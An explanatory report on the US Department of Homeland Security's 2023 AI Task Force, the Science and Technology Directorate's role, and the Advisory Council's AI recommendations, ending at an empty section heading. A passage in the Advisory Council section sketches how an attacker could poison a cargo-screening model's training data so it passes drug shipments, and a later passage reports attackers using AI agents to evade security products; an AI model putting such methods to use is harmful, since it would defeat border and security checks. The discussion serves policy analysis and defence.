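# The DHS Science and Technology Directorate, the 2023 AI Task Force and the Homeland Security Advisory Council's AI recommendations

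## What the Task Force and the Advisory Council were asked to do

In spring 2023 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) began two pieces of work on artificial intelligence. On 27 March Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas asked the Homeland Security Advisory Council, a panel of outsiders with a purely advisory role, to recommend how the department should use AI and defend against adversaries who use it. On 20 April he set up an internal body, the DHS Artificial Intelligence Task Force, and told it to apply AI to particular problems. Dimitri Kusnezov, who headed the department's research arm, the Science and Technology Directorate, was one of its two chairs. The Task Force had deadlines, and its orders included working out what to do with the Council's advice.

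### Three bodies and an earlier strategy

The government created DHS after the attacks of 11 September 2001 by merging twenty-two agencies into one department. By 2023 it had some 260,000 staff, according to Mayorkas's speech in the Council on Foreign Relations transcript *Tackling an Evolving Threat Landscape* (2023). Its agencies, known as components, run their own operations and AI systems. For example, Customs and Border Protection (CBP) inspects vehicles and cargo at the border, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helps defend power grids, pipelines and federal networks.

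The Directorate is the department's main research and development organisation. It does research in DHS laboratories, funds research elsewhere and oversees the operational testing of homeland security systems, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DHS S&T Directorate*. The Coast Guard and several other DHS components also fund their own research.

The Council dates from April 2003. In a 2022 Federal Register notice of changes to the charter, DHS described the Council's job as giving the Secretary independent, nonpartisan strategic advice. Members come from police forces, first responders, state, local and tribal government, business and universities. The Secretary can appoint and dismiss them. Mayorkas disbanded the Council, spent a year reviewing how to use it, and then revived it with new members and Jamie Gorelick, a deputy attorney general under President Clinton, as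 a co-chair, according to Defense Daily's *Mayorkas Restarts, Restocks Advisory Council*.

DHS already had an AI strategy when it gave the two bodies their tasks. DHS's *U.S. Department of Homeland Security Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2020), issued on 3 December 2020, set five goals: assess what AI would do to homeland security, invest in AI capabilities, reduce AI risks, build an AI workforce and earn public trust. Its two recurring concerns were responsible use and what it called adversarial use of AI. Responsible use meant that the department's own systems should be lawful and accurate, that staff should monitor them for bias, and that DHS should be open about them where it can. Adversarial use mostly meant the threat of hostile states and criminals using AI against the United States, such as for network intrusions and deepfakes, though under the third goal DHS also included attempts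 to compromise AI systems that others rely on.

The strategy acknowledged that DHS was already running AI systems without a department-wide approach to them. It promised an implementation plan setting out each component's roles, programmes and timelines, a yearly progress report to the Secretary, and an AI council of the department's own experts (separate from the Homeland Security Advisory Council). DHS never produced the implementation plan. The department's inspector general was still criticising its absence in early 2025, according to Nextgov's *DHS must do more to appropriately govern AI, watchdog finds* (2025). In spring 2023, DHS therefore had written goals but no agreed account of who would do what by when.

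### Asking the Council, directing the Task Force

DHS's *Homeland Security Advisory Council* (2023), the public notice of Mayorkas's March memorandum to the Council, lists six new subcommittees in four areas. Four subcommittees dealt with homeland security grants, alternatives to immigration detention, the future workplace and the skills of the workforce. The other two were grouped under the development of the department's AI strategy. One was to study how DHS could best use AI in its critical missions, and the other how it should build defences against the "nefarious use" of AI by an adversary. As worded, the second brief is narrower than the 2020 strategy's idea of AI risk, because it covers an adversary who uses AI but does not expressly cover one who attacks someone else's AI system.

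The subcommittees had to present their findings to the full Council, which would debate and vote on them in a public meeting in mid-to-late summer 2023. This was the Council's long-standing practice. An older charter, DHS's *HSAC Charter* of 2009, barred subcommittees from making decisions on the Council's behalf or reporting directly to the government.

Even a unanimous vote by the Advisory Council would not have been binding. Under title 5 of the US Code, federal advisory committees serve only to advise unless a statute or the president provides otherwise. Only the president or a federal officer may decide what action to take on their recommendations.

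The Task Force memorandum came just over three weeks later. Mayorkas addressed it, under the title *Establishment of a DHS Artificial Intelligence Task Force*, to Kusnezov as under secretary for science and technology, according to a letter by Representative Nancy Mace that the House Oversight Committee (2023) published. The memorandum named Kusnezov and Eric Hysen, the department's chief information officer, as co-chairs. They were to set the Task Force's working procedures and choose its support staff, according to Potomac Officers Club's *DHS Seeks Establishment of Internal Task Force Governing AI Use*. The Task Force would last one year unless Mayorkas extended it.

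Mayorkas announced the Task Force the next day, 21 April, in his speech at the Council on Foreign Relations, with Gorelick in the audience. He said he had "asked" the Advisory Council to study AI and deliver findings that would "help guide" the department, and that he was "directing" the creation of the Task Force, which would "drive specific applications". He was not waiting for the Advisory Council to finish because, he said, technology was moving so fast that the department had to act at once.

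Mayorkas set the Task Force's four tasks months before the Council was due to vote on anything, so those tasks cannot have come from the Council's recommendations.

### Four tasks and a deadline

FEDagent's *DHS Launches Artificial Intelligence Task Force, New Efforts on China Security* and Security Magazine give the four tasks in nearly the same words:

- **Supply chains and trade.** Use AI to screen cargo, identify imported goods made with forced labour, and manage risk.
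- **Fentanyl.** Use AI to detect shipments of the drug, trace and intercept the chemicals that go into it, and pick out the points in criminal networks most worth disrupting.
- **Online child sexual abuse.** Build AI into digital forensic tools, so that investigators can find and rescue victims and identify the perpetrators.
- **Critical infrastructure.** Work with government, industry and universities to assess how AI affects the department's ability to keep critical infrastructure secure.

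Mayorkas explained some of the choices in his speech. Fentanyl overdose deaths had risen from 46,802 in 2018 to 71,238 in 2021. The national clearing house for child sexual abuse material had received more than 32 million tips in 2022, corresponding to over 88 million images and videos. On 20 April, the day of the memorandum, DHS had also released a periodic review of its missions that added a sixth, combating crimes of exploitation, which covers both forced labour and child abuse.

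The first three tasks are about using AI. Only the infrastructure task, which required the Task Force to produce an assessment, concerns what AI might do to the country's defences. MeriTalk's *DHS Chief Sets AI Task Force to Evaluate Repercussions* said the Task Force would examine the negative repercussions of AI, but that doesn't describe most of what Mayorkas told it to do. The Council had the job of examining AI threats systematically.

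The co-chairs' first duty was to write a concept of operations, a document explaining how the Task Force would do its work, with milestones for each of its four tasks. Accounts of the deadline conflict. *Alejandro Mayorkas Launches New DHS AI Task Force & 90-Day Departmentwide Sprint* (Edwards, 2024) gives 60 days for the concept of operations and a progress report, and MeriTalk also gives 60 days for the milestones. FEDagent gives 45 days for the concept of operations, followed by a progress report every 60 days. The 60-day deadline has more support, but the difference matters little because both dates fell in June 2023. HSToday reported that Hysen told a Senate subcommittee that month that the Task Force was still early in its work.

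The Task Force also had to report regularly to Mayorkas on its own work and on AI efforts across the department. According to Security Magazine, it was also responsible for reviewing the Council's forthcoming recommendations on AI and implementing them "where appropriate". FEDagent and the Future of Life Institute's *DHS AI Task Force (AITF)* both omit that qualifier, which would mean the Council was in effect writing instructions for DHS. The qualifier meant that the Task Force had to consider every recommendation but could reject any of them, and this is the only reading that fits easily with the law on advisory committees.

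The Task Force's authority to give orders is less clear. The published accounts list its duties and deadlines but no power over a component's budget or operations. If CBP did not want a particular cargo-screening model, nothing in those accounts suggests that the co-chairs could have made it adopt the model without going back to the Secretary.

### Mace's two objections

Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, called the Task Force "a positive step forward" on the day of the announcement, in the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Statement on DHS Establishment of AI Task Force* (2023). Mace, a South Carolina Republican who chaired the House Oversight subcommittee on cybersecurity, information technology and government innovation, applauded the Task Force's goal in her 15 May letter to Mayorkas but raised two objections.

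One was that the Task Force neglected the border. More than 2.76 million people had crossed the south-west border illegally in fiscal year 2022, Mace wrote, yet the memorandum did not contain the terms "illegal immigration", "irregular migration", "border patrol agents" or "border security". The other was that the Task Force would complicate an approach to AI across the federal government that was already fragmented. Mace asked for a staff briefing by 25 May on how the Task Force would "advise" the department's response at the border and how DHS would fit its work to the administration's other AI initiatives. (Advising was really the Council's job. The Task Force was there to get things built.)

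The border objection is right about the wording of the four tasks but only partly right about their substance. Screening cargo and intercepting fentanyl are border work, much of it done at ports of entry. The tasks do leave out migration, which was the subject of Mace's 2.76 million figure.

The closest thing to a public reply is Hysen's appearance before Mace's subcommittee on 14 September 2023, the day Mayorkas named him the department's first Chief AI Officer. Hysen (2023), in *How are Federal Agencies Harnessing Artificial Intelligence?*, began with the border crossing at San Ysidro, California, where more than 40,000 passenger vehicles cross every day and an officer has less than a minute to judge each one. In one recent case, a CBP machine-learning model took under 1.4 seconds to flag a suspicious pattern in a car's crossing history. The officer sent the car for a second inspection,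 and colleagues found over 75 kilograms of narcotics in its rear panels and fuel tank. Referrals from such models had led to 240 seizures so far that year. The Border Patrol had also deployed more than 200 mobile surveillance towers along the south-west border, which use computer vision to detect possible threats and alert agents, who decide what to do.

These figures show that DHS was using AI at the border, but not that the Task Force was. Hysen credited the models to CBP and the towers to the Border Patrol, which is part of CBP, and the year's seizure count includes months before the Task Force existed. Likewise, he credited Homeland Security Investigations, another part of the department, with an operation that identified 311 previously unknown victims of child abuse, in which investigators used AI to enhance old images. The only concrete project that Hysen placed under the Task Force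 in his written statement was a plan to try out generative AI tools for research and routine drafting by employees.

The numbers are also a poor measure of performance. Hysen did not say how many referrals turned up nothing or how many seizures officers made without a model's help, so the 240 figure could reflect a very good system or a mediocre one that flags many cars. For the towers, the only figure is the number along the border.

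Mace did not pursue the matter. In the transcript, the House Oversight Committee's *How Are Federal Agencies Harnessing Artificial Intelligence?* (2024), she directs all her questions to Arati Prabhakar, the White House science adviser, rather than to Hysen. Hysen did not mention the May letter in his statement. When another member asked about cyberattacks, he said that Mayorkas had directed the Task Force to examine how AI could help secure critical infrastructure, and that DHS was working with its cybersecurity agency to help operators protect their own AI. So at least one of the four tasks was under way in some form.

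Mace's letter gave weak evidence of fragmentation. It cited the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a Commerce Department agency's plan to write a report, and a pending order on keeping American technology investment out of China. Only the first was guidance that DHS might apply to its own systems. Mace had a stronger case by September. Congress had required the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to tell agencies how to acquire and use AI, but that guidance was more than two years late, so departments were writing their own rules. But the White House was responsible for that delay, which would have happened with or without a DHS task force.

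Hysen answered that the department was moving "in lockstep" with the rest of the executive branch. He cited the 2020 executive order on trustworthy AI, under which DHS had published an inventory of 41 AI uses, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk framework, which DHS was "working to implement". This is plausible as a statement of intent, and nothing in the hearing showed the Task Force working against another agency's policy. It was also an easy claim to make at the time, because the OMB guidance did not exist yet and Prabhakar told the subcommittee that the White House was still writing its own executive order on AI.

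DHS had a patchy record of following the rules that already existed. At the hearing, Mace cited a Stanford white paper's finding that DHS had left an important facial recognition programme out of its inventory. Five months later the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, checked the two cybersecurity entries and found that one was not AI, according to Nextgov's *DHS inventory of AI systems for cybersecurity is ‘not accurate’* (2024). For the other, a tool that detects personal information, GAO found that DHS had fully adopted four of eleven key practices for managing AI. It would be unfair to generalise from a single tool, but the inspector general's 2025 audit was broader. It found that DHS had reported thirteen AI uses at least a year late and that the Task Force had still not finished updating the 2020 strategy, according to Biometric Update's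 *DHS struggles to implement AI strategy amid federal policy shifts*.

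## Which work fell to the Science and Technology Directorate

The Directorate researched and tested technology, and the components operated it. Although Kusnezov co-chaired the Task Force, his Directorate was not responsible for everything the Task Force produced, or for the AI that the components were already running. The division of work is clearest for face recognition, where Hysen, rather than the Directorate, had the power to approve a system.

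### Leading the Task Force

The Directorate has had research duties since 2003. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Science and Technology Directorate (S&T)*, the law makes the under secretary responsible for advising the Secretary on research priorities, carrying out research and development, testing for vulnerabilities, coordinating research across the department and transferring useful technology to others. These duties do not include running border crossings or airport checkpoints. HSToday's profile of Kusnezov describes a Directorate that looks for gaps in what the department's components can do, works out what might fill them and tests the results.

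Kusnezov separately co-chaired the Task Force with Hysen, and they shared responsibility for its procedures, staffing and concept of operations. In the published accounts, neither man has a casting vote, so a serious disagreement would presumably have gone to Mayorkas.

The Future of Life Institute describes the leadership of the Task Force as joint, and Hysen told the House in September 2023 that he led it "alongside" Kusnezov. Mayorkas addressed the memorandum to Kusnezov, which could suggest that the Directorate had the lead, but the published accounts don't show him giving any of the four tasks to the Directorate alone. That would have been strange, since the work depended on the components. For example, the Directorate could help develop a tool for finding fentanyl in cargo, but CBP officers would have to use it.

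### The AI Policy Working Group

In September 2023 DHS published two AI policies that the Task Force had written, according to HSToday. Writing policies was not one of the four tasks, so within five months either the Task Force's job had grown or its chairs had interpreted their orders broadly.

The more general of the two, Policy Statement 139-06, covers how components acquire and use AI. It also provided for an AI Policy Working Group of six officials. Kusnezov and Hysen sat on it with the heads of procurement (Paul Courtney), civil rights and civil liberties (Shoba Sivaprasad Wadhia), privacy (Mason Clutter) and policy (Rob Silvers). The group was to coordinate with the Task Force and recommend to Mayorkas a lasting way to govern AI in the department. Components were to consult the group about reducing the risks of their own AI systems.

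The Working Group overlapped heavily with the Task Force, as both co-chairs belonged to both bodies. It added officials whose job includes objecting to bad uses of AI, above all those responsible for privacy and civil rights. Membership of the group is the only duty under Policy Statement 139-06 that HSToday ascribes to Kusnezov. By that account, the policy gave the Directorate one of six seats on a body that could recommend rules but not impose them.

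The policy also included a plan for a risk management framework to evaluate every use of AI early on. In the 2025 audit, the inspector general was still urging the Working Group to develop one, according to Biometric Update.

### Testing face recognition

The other policy, Directive 026-11, covers face recognition and is much more specific about who does what. Kusnezov was responsible for scientific and engineering support, accuracy measures and testing procedures. Hysen, as chief information officer, oversaw how the department bought and ran face recognition systems, and approved their use jointly with the head of the component concerned. Silvers led on strategy and compliance. The under secretary for management was responsible for the directive as a whole.

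The Directorate could tell Hysen how well a system worked, but it did not decide whether a component could use it. In urgent cases, Hysen could provisionally approve a new use for 30 days, with notice to the policy, privacy and civil rights offices. The Directorate is not among the offices to be notified. The component had to start the ordinary compliance steps within the 30 days, but it could in principle have begun using a system before the Directorate's staff had looked at it.

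DHS later published results for eight priority uses in a report the directive required. According to Biometric Update's *DHS releases ‘comprehensive’ report on use of face biometric systems*, the reviewers combined direct tests with operating statistics and outside parties' test results, and compared demographic groups where they could. Systems in full operation worked more than 99% of the time on average. One of these, the airport checkpoint system run by DHS's Transportation Security Administration (TSA), compares a traveller's live photograph with the one on their identity document. It scored above 99% for both capturing and matching faces, with uniform results across demographic groups.

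The results for CBP were less clear. In some of its systems, success rates for matching differed by up to 2 or 3% according to skin tone, race and age, and the lowest rate for any group was 97%. DHS had designed the tests to detect only differences of 5% or more, so they could neither confirm that these gaps were real nor rule out a modest bias. A modest gap can matter, because a group with a 97% success rate has three times the failure rate of a group with 99%.

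These are all success rates. Biometric Update gives no figures for false matches, in which a system treats two different people as the same person. A false match could let an impostor through a checkpoint or lead criminal investigators to an innocent person. Homeland Security Investigations uses face recognition, including a tool from the company Clearview AI, to identify victims and perpetrators of child abuse. As a safeguard, DHS requires agents to review each lead and find other evidence before they take enforcement action.

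It is also unclear how many of the eight reviews the Directorate carried out itself, since Biometric Update does not separate the results by tester.

### One system from rollout to repair

TSA PreCheck's touchless identity system had the weakest result, and its division of work is the easiest to follow. In September 2023 Hysen told the House that TSA had started rolling out touchless PreCheck at selected airports. Passengers who opted in could check a bag, clear security and board with a quick photo. Hysen called the algorithms "thoroughly tested".

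The later review treated the system as a prototype. It found that the face matching worked well, but that the algorithm that first checks whether a photograph contains a face was right only 88% to 97% of the time, depending on the passenger's skin tone, race, gender and age. If those are the rates for the worst-served and best-served groups, the algorithm failed about four times as often for the worst-served group.

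TSA responded by adding a manual photograph, which took two or three extra seconds. It also began evaluating replacement algorithms with the Directorate. Under Directive 026-11, Kusnezov was responsible for the test procedures and Hysen for approving the system's use, while TSA ran the checkpoint. The testing was useful because it exposed a fault that TSA could work around. But DHS published the fault only after TSA had put the system into airports, which makes Hysen's description "thoroughly tested" look premature.

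There is less public evidence of the Directorate's role in cargo and vehicle screening. In his oral testimony, Hysen called the model behind the San Ysidro drug seizure "one of our machine learning models" and did not say who had developed or tested it. The Directorate's known contribution is to equipment. In 2025 it field-tested a low-energy portal scanner intended to find contraband or trafficking victims in passenger vehicles, according to UAS Vision's *DHS Science and Technology Directorate*. Its Transportation Security Laboratory also made prototype kits for checking that scanners detect illicit drugs. This research and testing does not establish that the Directorate built or tested the model CBP used at San Ysidro.

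### The study of adversarial AI

The Directorate also produced a study of AI threats under its own name, *Risks and Mitigation Strategies for Adversarial Artificial Intelligence Threats*, which the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lists in its *Partner AI Publications*. The study introduces adversarial AI and explores future threats, the risks they pose and ways to reduce them. Its purpose was to help DHS develop a "risk-informed approach", which means putting effort where the risk is greatest.

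CISA credits the study to the Directorate and does not mention the Task Force. Kusnezov headed both, but that alone does not make the study a Task Force product.

CISA's description refers to both "threats and vulnerabilities", so "adversarial AI" here could cover adversaries who use AI, adversaries who attack other people's AI, or both. The difference affects who has to act. Almost every component would have to deal with an attacker who uses a deepfake generator, but an attack that corrupts a cargo-screening model would fall first to whoever secures that model. Policy Statement 139-06 made the department's information technology security programme, not the Directorate, responsible for writing security requirements for the department's own AI.

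Kusnezov mostly talked about adversaries who use AI. "I worry a lot about the adversarial side of AI," he told a technology conference in Washington in autumn 2023, MeriTalk reported. He called it "beyond a cyber problem" and gave as examples the undermining of democratic institutions and transnational repression, in which governments threaten or silence people living abroad. HSToday's profile described his concern that networks, sensors and smart devices create openings for hostile AI. He used the word "non-linearities" for the effects of several advanced technologies converging, and thought the change under way would affect every sector of the economy.

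These remarks are quite different from the Task Force's orders, which were mostly about putting AI to use. In them, Kusnezov comes across more as a science adviser thinking about the next threat than as the manager of a cargo-screening project. That fits the Directorate's legal role quite well and may also help explain why the operational examples tended to come from Hysen.

According to ExecutiveGov, a later 99-page report, *Impacts of Adversarial Use of Generative AI on Homeland Security*, recommends using several defences together against digital forgeries. It also discusses how trained people and automated analysis of context can help detect deepfakes.

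### The $5 million request

Budget requests are another way to check who was responsible for what. In the *Department of Homeland Security* chapter of its 2025 budget, the White House asked for $5 million to open an AI office at DHS that would coordinate the department's use of AI, promote innovation and manage risks to rights and safety.

None of this money was for the Science and Technology Directorate. The new office was to be part of the Management Directorate, a separate part of DHS, where it would support Hysen and the Task Force, according to Federal News Network's *House appropriators pan DHS plans for ‘chief employee experience officer’* (2024). Its planned work included computing infrastructure and preparing data for AI models. Kusnezov might have benefited as co-chair of the Task Force. The White House also asked for further AI funds for existing programmes at CBP, Immigration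 and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and the Federal Emergency Management Agency, which all run their own operations.

A president's budget is a request to Congress, so the Future of Life Institute's *Chief AI Officer (CAIO)* goes too far when it describes the 2025 budget as having "established" the office. In June 2024 the House appropriations subcommittee for homeland security approved a spending bill that left out the $5 million, and the Senate had not yet released its own bill. The request also assumed that the Task Force would still exist, although its first year ended in April 2024, months before the 2025 fiscal year began.

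### The Directorate's AI work in 2026

Kusnezov left office in January 2025, and Pedro Allende now heads the Directorate. One of its top three priorities is biosurveillance, which at DHS means detecting and countering biological, chemical and agricultural threats, according to Wilkinson (2026), *DHS plans ‘large investments’ in biosurveillance as it ramps up capabilities*. The Directorate's chief scientist, Samuel Howerton, said he regularly thinks about the release of a biological agent through malice or a scientist's stupidity.

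AI is meant to help by finding signs of an attack or outbreak in large amounts of sensor data. In May 2026 DHS asked companies how AI could improve biosurveillance and anomaly detection, and in September the Directorate opened a prize competition for algorithms that identify biological threats. Both are early steps. The Directorate already tests detectors in the New York subway, where a single box may hold about 16 technologies, and it may add sites in Austin, Miami and Seattle. Julie Brewer, the deputy under secretary, promised "large investments" and new staff but gave no figure. David Alexander, the Directorate's senior science adviser, cautioned that no single technology would solve the problem.

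The Directorate also works on deepfakes and identity fraud. In September 2026 it expanded its Remote Identity Validation Rally, a programme for technology that checks people's identities online, according to Newsroom America. Developers can apply to work on validating documents, matching selfies and detecting attacks, and the programme also covers sharing deepfake data. For fiscal 2027 DHS has requested $73.9 million for the Directorate's research on cybersecurity, infrastructure and national resilience, according to Deltek's *Department of Homeland Security FY 2027 Budget Request Highlights*. Part of the money would go to technology for making AI secure and reliable.

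Offices outside the Directorate still control the components' AI. Wilkinson (2026) reported in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* that a revised DHS directive, which took effect in September 2026, lets the Chief AI Officer waive any of its requirements, even its bans on particular uses. That month, ICE awarded a $125 million contract for services that could monitor a million people. An ICE spokesperson said that if the contractor used AI, staff of ICE's chief information officer would check that use against the directive.

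## What the Advisory Council recommended on using AI and on AI threats

Two subcommittees of the Advisory Council worked on AI, one on the department's use of it and the other on adversaries' use. The first wrote a 21-page public report calling for a central AI office, and the Council approved the report in September 2023. The second wrote a restricted draft, and DHS scheduled a closed meeting in August for the Council to vote on it. No public record confirms that the vote took place.

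### Why there were two subcommittees

Mayorkas, not the Council, made the split, and DHS gave no reason for it in its notice of the March tasking. The split matches his remark that April, reported by HSToday, that the Council's findings would help guide "our use of it and defense against it".

A likely reason is that the two halves needed different evidence. Someone studying how AI could speed up cargo inspection can talk to CBP and software companies and publish the results, but someone studying how smugglers might use AI will want to see intelligence and open investigations, which DHS would be reluctant to publish.

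An AI threat is harm from an adversary who uses AI or attacks an AI system that others rely on. Responsible use refers to the rules for DHS's own AI, which cover lawfulness, testing, bias, privacy and human judgement. The two overlap when an adversary attacks an AI system that DHS runs.

Suppose a criminal generates photographs of a flooded house and uses them to claim disaster relief. The threats subcommittee's brief clearly covered this kind of fraud. The problem has grown since 2023. Attackers can now use AI to make high-quality deepfakes and phishing messages, according to GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026). DHS doesn't own the image generator, and its policies on testing and bias wouldn't restrain the criminal. But if DHS bought an AI tool to detect fake photographs, the rules on responsible use would apply, because the tool could reject honest claims.

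An attacker who corrupts a screening model's training data is harder to classify. Hysen told the House that AI models would do the first review of CBP's cargo scans, because having officers check every scan would slow trade badly or require many more of them. Such a model could learn from past scans what ordinary cargo looks like. If an attacker added scans of hidden drugs labelled as harmless, the model might learn to pass similar loads. Officers would concentrate on the shipments it flagged, so they might never look at the others.

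This is an AI threat even if the attacker used no AI. It is also a matter of responsible use, since DHS has to secure and test its own model. Policy Statement 139-06 commits the department to protecting its AI from cyberattacks and "malicious degradation of algorithmic functions", according to HSToday. Neither subcommittee clearly had the job of studying such attacks, which is a weakness in how Mayorkas divided the work.

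A DHS face-matching system that makes more errors for one group is a problem of responsible use, because no adversary causes the errors. According to DHS (2023), Directive 026-11 requires the department to test such systems for unintended bias and let US citizens opt out of certain uses outside law enforcement, and it bars enforcement action based on a face match alone. An adversary could still exploit the errors. If the system wrongly matched strangers within one group more often, an impostor from that group would have a better chance of getting through.

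### The public report

The following account of the public report is based on its published summary and press reports, which don't name the subcommittee's members, describe its evidence or list every recommendation.

The summary of DHS's *HSAC Artificial Intelligence Mission Focused Subcommittee Final Report* (2023) gives four examples of what AI could improve if DHS used it in an "ethical, informed, and responsible manner": transport security, the speed of migrant processing, supply chains and the interception of contraband. Three are close to the Task Force's existing work. The exception, migrant processing, partly fills the gap that Mace had complained about in May.

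The summary does not explain how AI would speed up migrant processing. Hysen gave one possibility in his House testimony. He said US Citizenship and Immigration Services, which decides applications for immigration benefits, planned to use AI to keep simple cases moving so that officers could spend more time on risky ones.

The subcommittee also described the 2020 AI strategy as "a comprehensive plan". That was generous, given the missing implementation plan.

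The council's main known recommendation was a central AI office. *DHS Advisory Council Approves Recommendations on AI Use, Workforce Development, Grant Program* (Bennet, 2023) reports that the office would be able to enforce policy and would use the department's data systems and "lakes" (large stores of raw data, often from many sources) to make operations more efficient. *DHS Council Subcommittees Recommend Workforce, AI Process Improvements* (Potomac Officers Club, 2023) says the office's purpose would be to promote the use of AI inside DHS.

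These accounts are compatible, but the jobs of promoting AI and enforcing policy conflict, because enforcement sometimes means stopping projects that the promoters want to go ahead. If the same staff did both jobs, wanting to succeed at promoting AI would give them a reason to enforce policy less strictly.

The Council considered the report at its public meeting in Washington on 14 September 2023. DHS had put four draft reports on the agenda and promised to send them to members of the public who registered. Bennet lists the reports on AI, the workforce and homeland security grants as approved, but does not list the fourth, on alternatives to immigration detention. The workforce report also briefly addressed AI. According to MeriTalk, it suggested that DHS give priority to how its employees can use new technologies such as generative AI.

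### Keeping humans involved

The Council amended the AI report to maintain human involvement in decisions made with AI, according to Potomac Officers Club, which cites a DHS press release. Neither press account gives the amendment's wording, so it could require a person to make every decision, to be able to step in, or only to review a decision if the people affected complain.

The strictest version would fit the drug seizure at San Ysidro, where a CBP model flagged a car and an officer chose to search it. It fits Hysen's plan for cargo scans less well, because an officer would examine only the shipments that the model flagged, and the model would in effect make the decision on the rest. An amendment that covered only flagged shipments would leave out most of the shipments the model screened, including any in which it missed something.

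The breadth of the term "AI" raises a similar problem. In comments to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, DHS (2021) used a definition that covers systems that make predictions or recommendations as well as those that make decisions. An officer who formally makes the decision may still follow the system's recommendation nearly every time, especially with less than a minute for each car. To find out whether officers' judgement affected decisions, DHS would have to record how often they overruled the model and how often they were right to.

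The amendment was unlikely to meet resistance from the department. On the day of the Council's meeting, DHS and Defense Department officials told lawmakers that human decision-making would remain key to their use of AI (Wilson, 2023, *DOD, DHS Officials Say Human Oversight Key To AI Utilization*). That day, DHS also published its rule against acting on a face match alone. The amendment would have gone further than this rule if it extended similar protection to other systems, such as those for cargo or immigration applications, but it is unclear from the press accounts whether it did.

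### A central office or control by the components

The best argument for leaving control with the components is that their uses of AI have little in common. According to Hysen, in September 2023 the Coast Guard was working with the Defense Department on spotting small objects at sea, the Federal Emergency Management Agency was exploring ways to simplify grant applications, and the Secret Service was assessing tools for finding suspicious activity in complex data. A central official would know less about search and rescue than the Coast Guard does. If every new model needed that official's approval, useful projects could stall for reasons unrelated to safety.

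But the components' systems raise many of the same questions about accuracy, bias and disclosure. A component that has paid for a system and wants to use it is also a poor judge of whether the system is good enough. A central office could apply the same tests everywhere and share each component's lessons with the others.

Later evidence supports giving somebody the power to enforce the rules. In a 2025 audit, the inspector general praised DHS for appointing a Chief AI Officer and setting up working groups and task forces, but found 20 areas that needed improvement, Nextgov reported. One weakness was the department's review of face recognition, which remained inadequate despite the new policies, according to Biometric Update. The audit doesn't prove that the Council's office would have done better, but it is evidence against relying on coordination alone.

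Enforcement also depends on whether central officials want it. *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) argues that DHS and ICE have failed to meet even the Trump administration's minimal standards for disclosing their use of AI. The Chief AI Officer can hold every component to the September 2026 directive, but can also waive it and may be able to excuse them all.

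The proposal to let the office draw on the whole department's data is harder to defend without more detail. Pooled data could help CBP connect a suspicious shipment with an earlier investigation. It could also let immigration agents search information that a family gave to get disaster relief after a flood. An attacker who corrupted the shared data could damage several components' models at once. Press accounts of the recommendation mention the gain in efficiency but no limits on who could use which data.

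The joint approvals in DHS's own face recognition directive offered a compromise, because they give the centre a veto without requiring it to run border crossings. An earlier Council report had also called for central oversight of the whole department's use of biometrics, by a Biometrics Oversight and Coordination Council chaired by the deputy secretary, according to Defense Daily's *Biometrics Need Elevated Oversight, Coordination At DHS, Panel Says*. As the department's second-ranking official, the deputy secretary could settle a dispute between components. The proposed AI office's authority would depend heavily on whom its head reported to, which the press accounts do not include.

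### The restricted report on AI threats

DHS's *Meeting; Homeland Security Advisory Council* (2023) set out two tasks for the AI Threats and Defense Subcommittee, which were to assess how adversaries could use AI systems and to recommend research strategies and defence initiatives against such use. The first task covers AI systems that adversaries could "utilize" or "leverage". "Leverage" might include turning CBP's own model against CBP, but the second task concerns adversaries' use of AI.

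The subcommittee's draft was marked For Official Use Only, which covers sensitive information that the government wants to keep from general release, and Law Enforcement Sensitive, which covers information that could harm police work if it got out. Neither marking makes a document classified.

DHS scheduled a virtual meeting of the full Council for 29 August 2023, from 4 to 5 p.m. In that hour, members were to hear a briefing from the subcommittee's leaders, deliberate, vote on the draft and hear remarks from senior officials. (The notice gives the day as a Thursday, but 29 August was a Tuesday.)

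Federal law requires advisory committees to meet in public unless the president or the head of the agency finds a legal ground to close a meeting. Mayorkas relied on two exemptions, one for law enforcement records and one for information whose release could significantly frustrate a proposed agency action. The phrase "proposed agency action" is standard legal language, so it is weak evidence that DHS already had a particular action in mind.

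The public could comment in writing on the draft until 25 August but could not read it. That made the invitation much less useful than the one for the September meeting, for which DHS offered to send out the drafts.

It is unknown whether the Council voted on the threats report. DHS described the threats subcommittee's task in its 14 September press release but did not mention a report or a vote. The threats draft was not on the agenda for that day's public meeting. Its absence is equally consistent with a vote in August and a postponement, because DHS would have had reason to keep a restricted draft off a public agenda either way. No version of the draft appears to be public, so there is no sound basis for describing its recommendations or crediting it with any later policy.

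### Public sources on AI threats

Other documents on AI threats cannot substitute for the restricted draft. The Directorate's study of adversarial AI was separate, as was the Council's public 2019 report on AI and machine learning. Thad Allen, a retired head of the Coast Guard, chaired the Council's Emerging Technologies Subcommittee at the time, and the former Washington police chief Cathy Lanier was vice chair. Defense Daily reported that they briefed Kirstjen Nielsen, then the Secretary, on their progress, including on policy for countering drones. The 2019 report came before the department's first AI strategy and before Mayorkas replaced the Council's members, so it cannot be used to infer what the 2023 subcommittee concluded.

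DHS also assessed AI threats in its 2024 Homeland Threat Assessment, which is separate from the Council's work. DHS warned that AI tools could enable larger, faster and more evasive cyberattacks on targets such as pipelines and railways, according to a department release that SecurityInfoWatch published. It also concluded that China and other states were developing AI that could undermine American cyber defences, including generative programs that support malware attacks. Inside Cybersecurity's *DHS threat assessment raises concerns over use of AI-developed malware* (2024) reported that DHS was also concerned about attackers using AI to help write software.

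These warnings all concern adversaries who use AI. They mostly describe what AI tools might make possible, and include no count of attacks or estimate of how much AI had helped the attackers.

By November 2026 GAO could cite actual incidents from industry reports. In one, from June 2026, an attacker used several AI agents to test malicious code against different security products and find ways to avoid detection. In another, from February, an attacker with little skill used commercial AI services in a widespread campaign and broke into several devices with stolen passwords. The warning about scale has therefore held up well. However, the devices in the February case had weak passwords and no second login check, so ordinary security measures might have been enough to stop the attack.

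## How far the 2023 work shaped later DHS policy

Between August 2023 and April 2024, DHS adopted two AI policies, appointed a Chief AI Officer, began recruiting AI specialists, published a roadmap and set up a new advisory board. The Task Force wrote the two policies. The Council's influence is much harder to identify, partly because DHS often acted before the Council voted and Congress or the president had ordered several of the measures.

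### Four tests of influence

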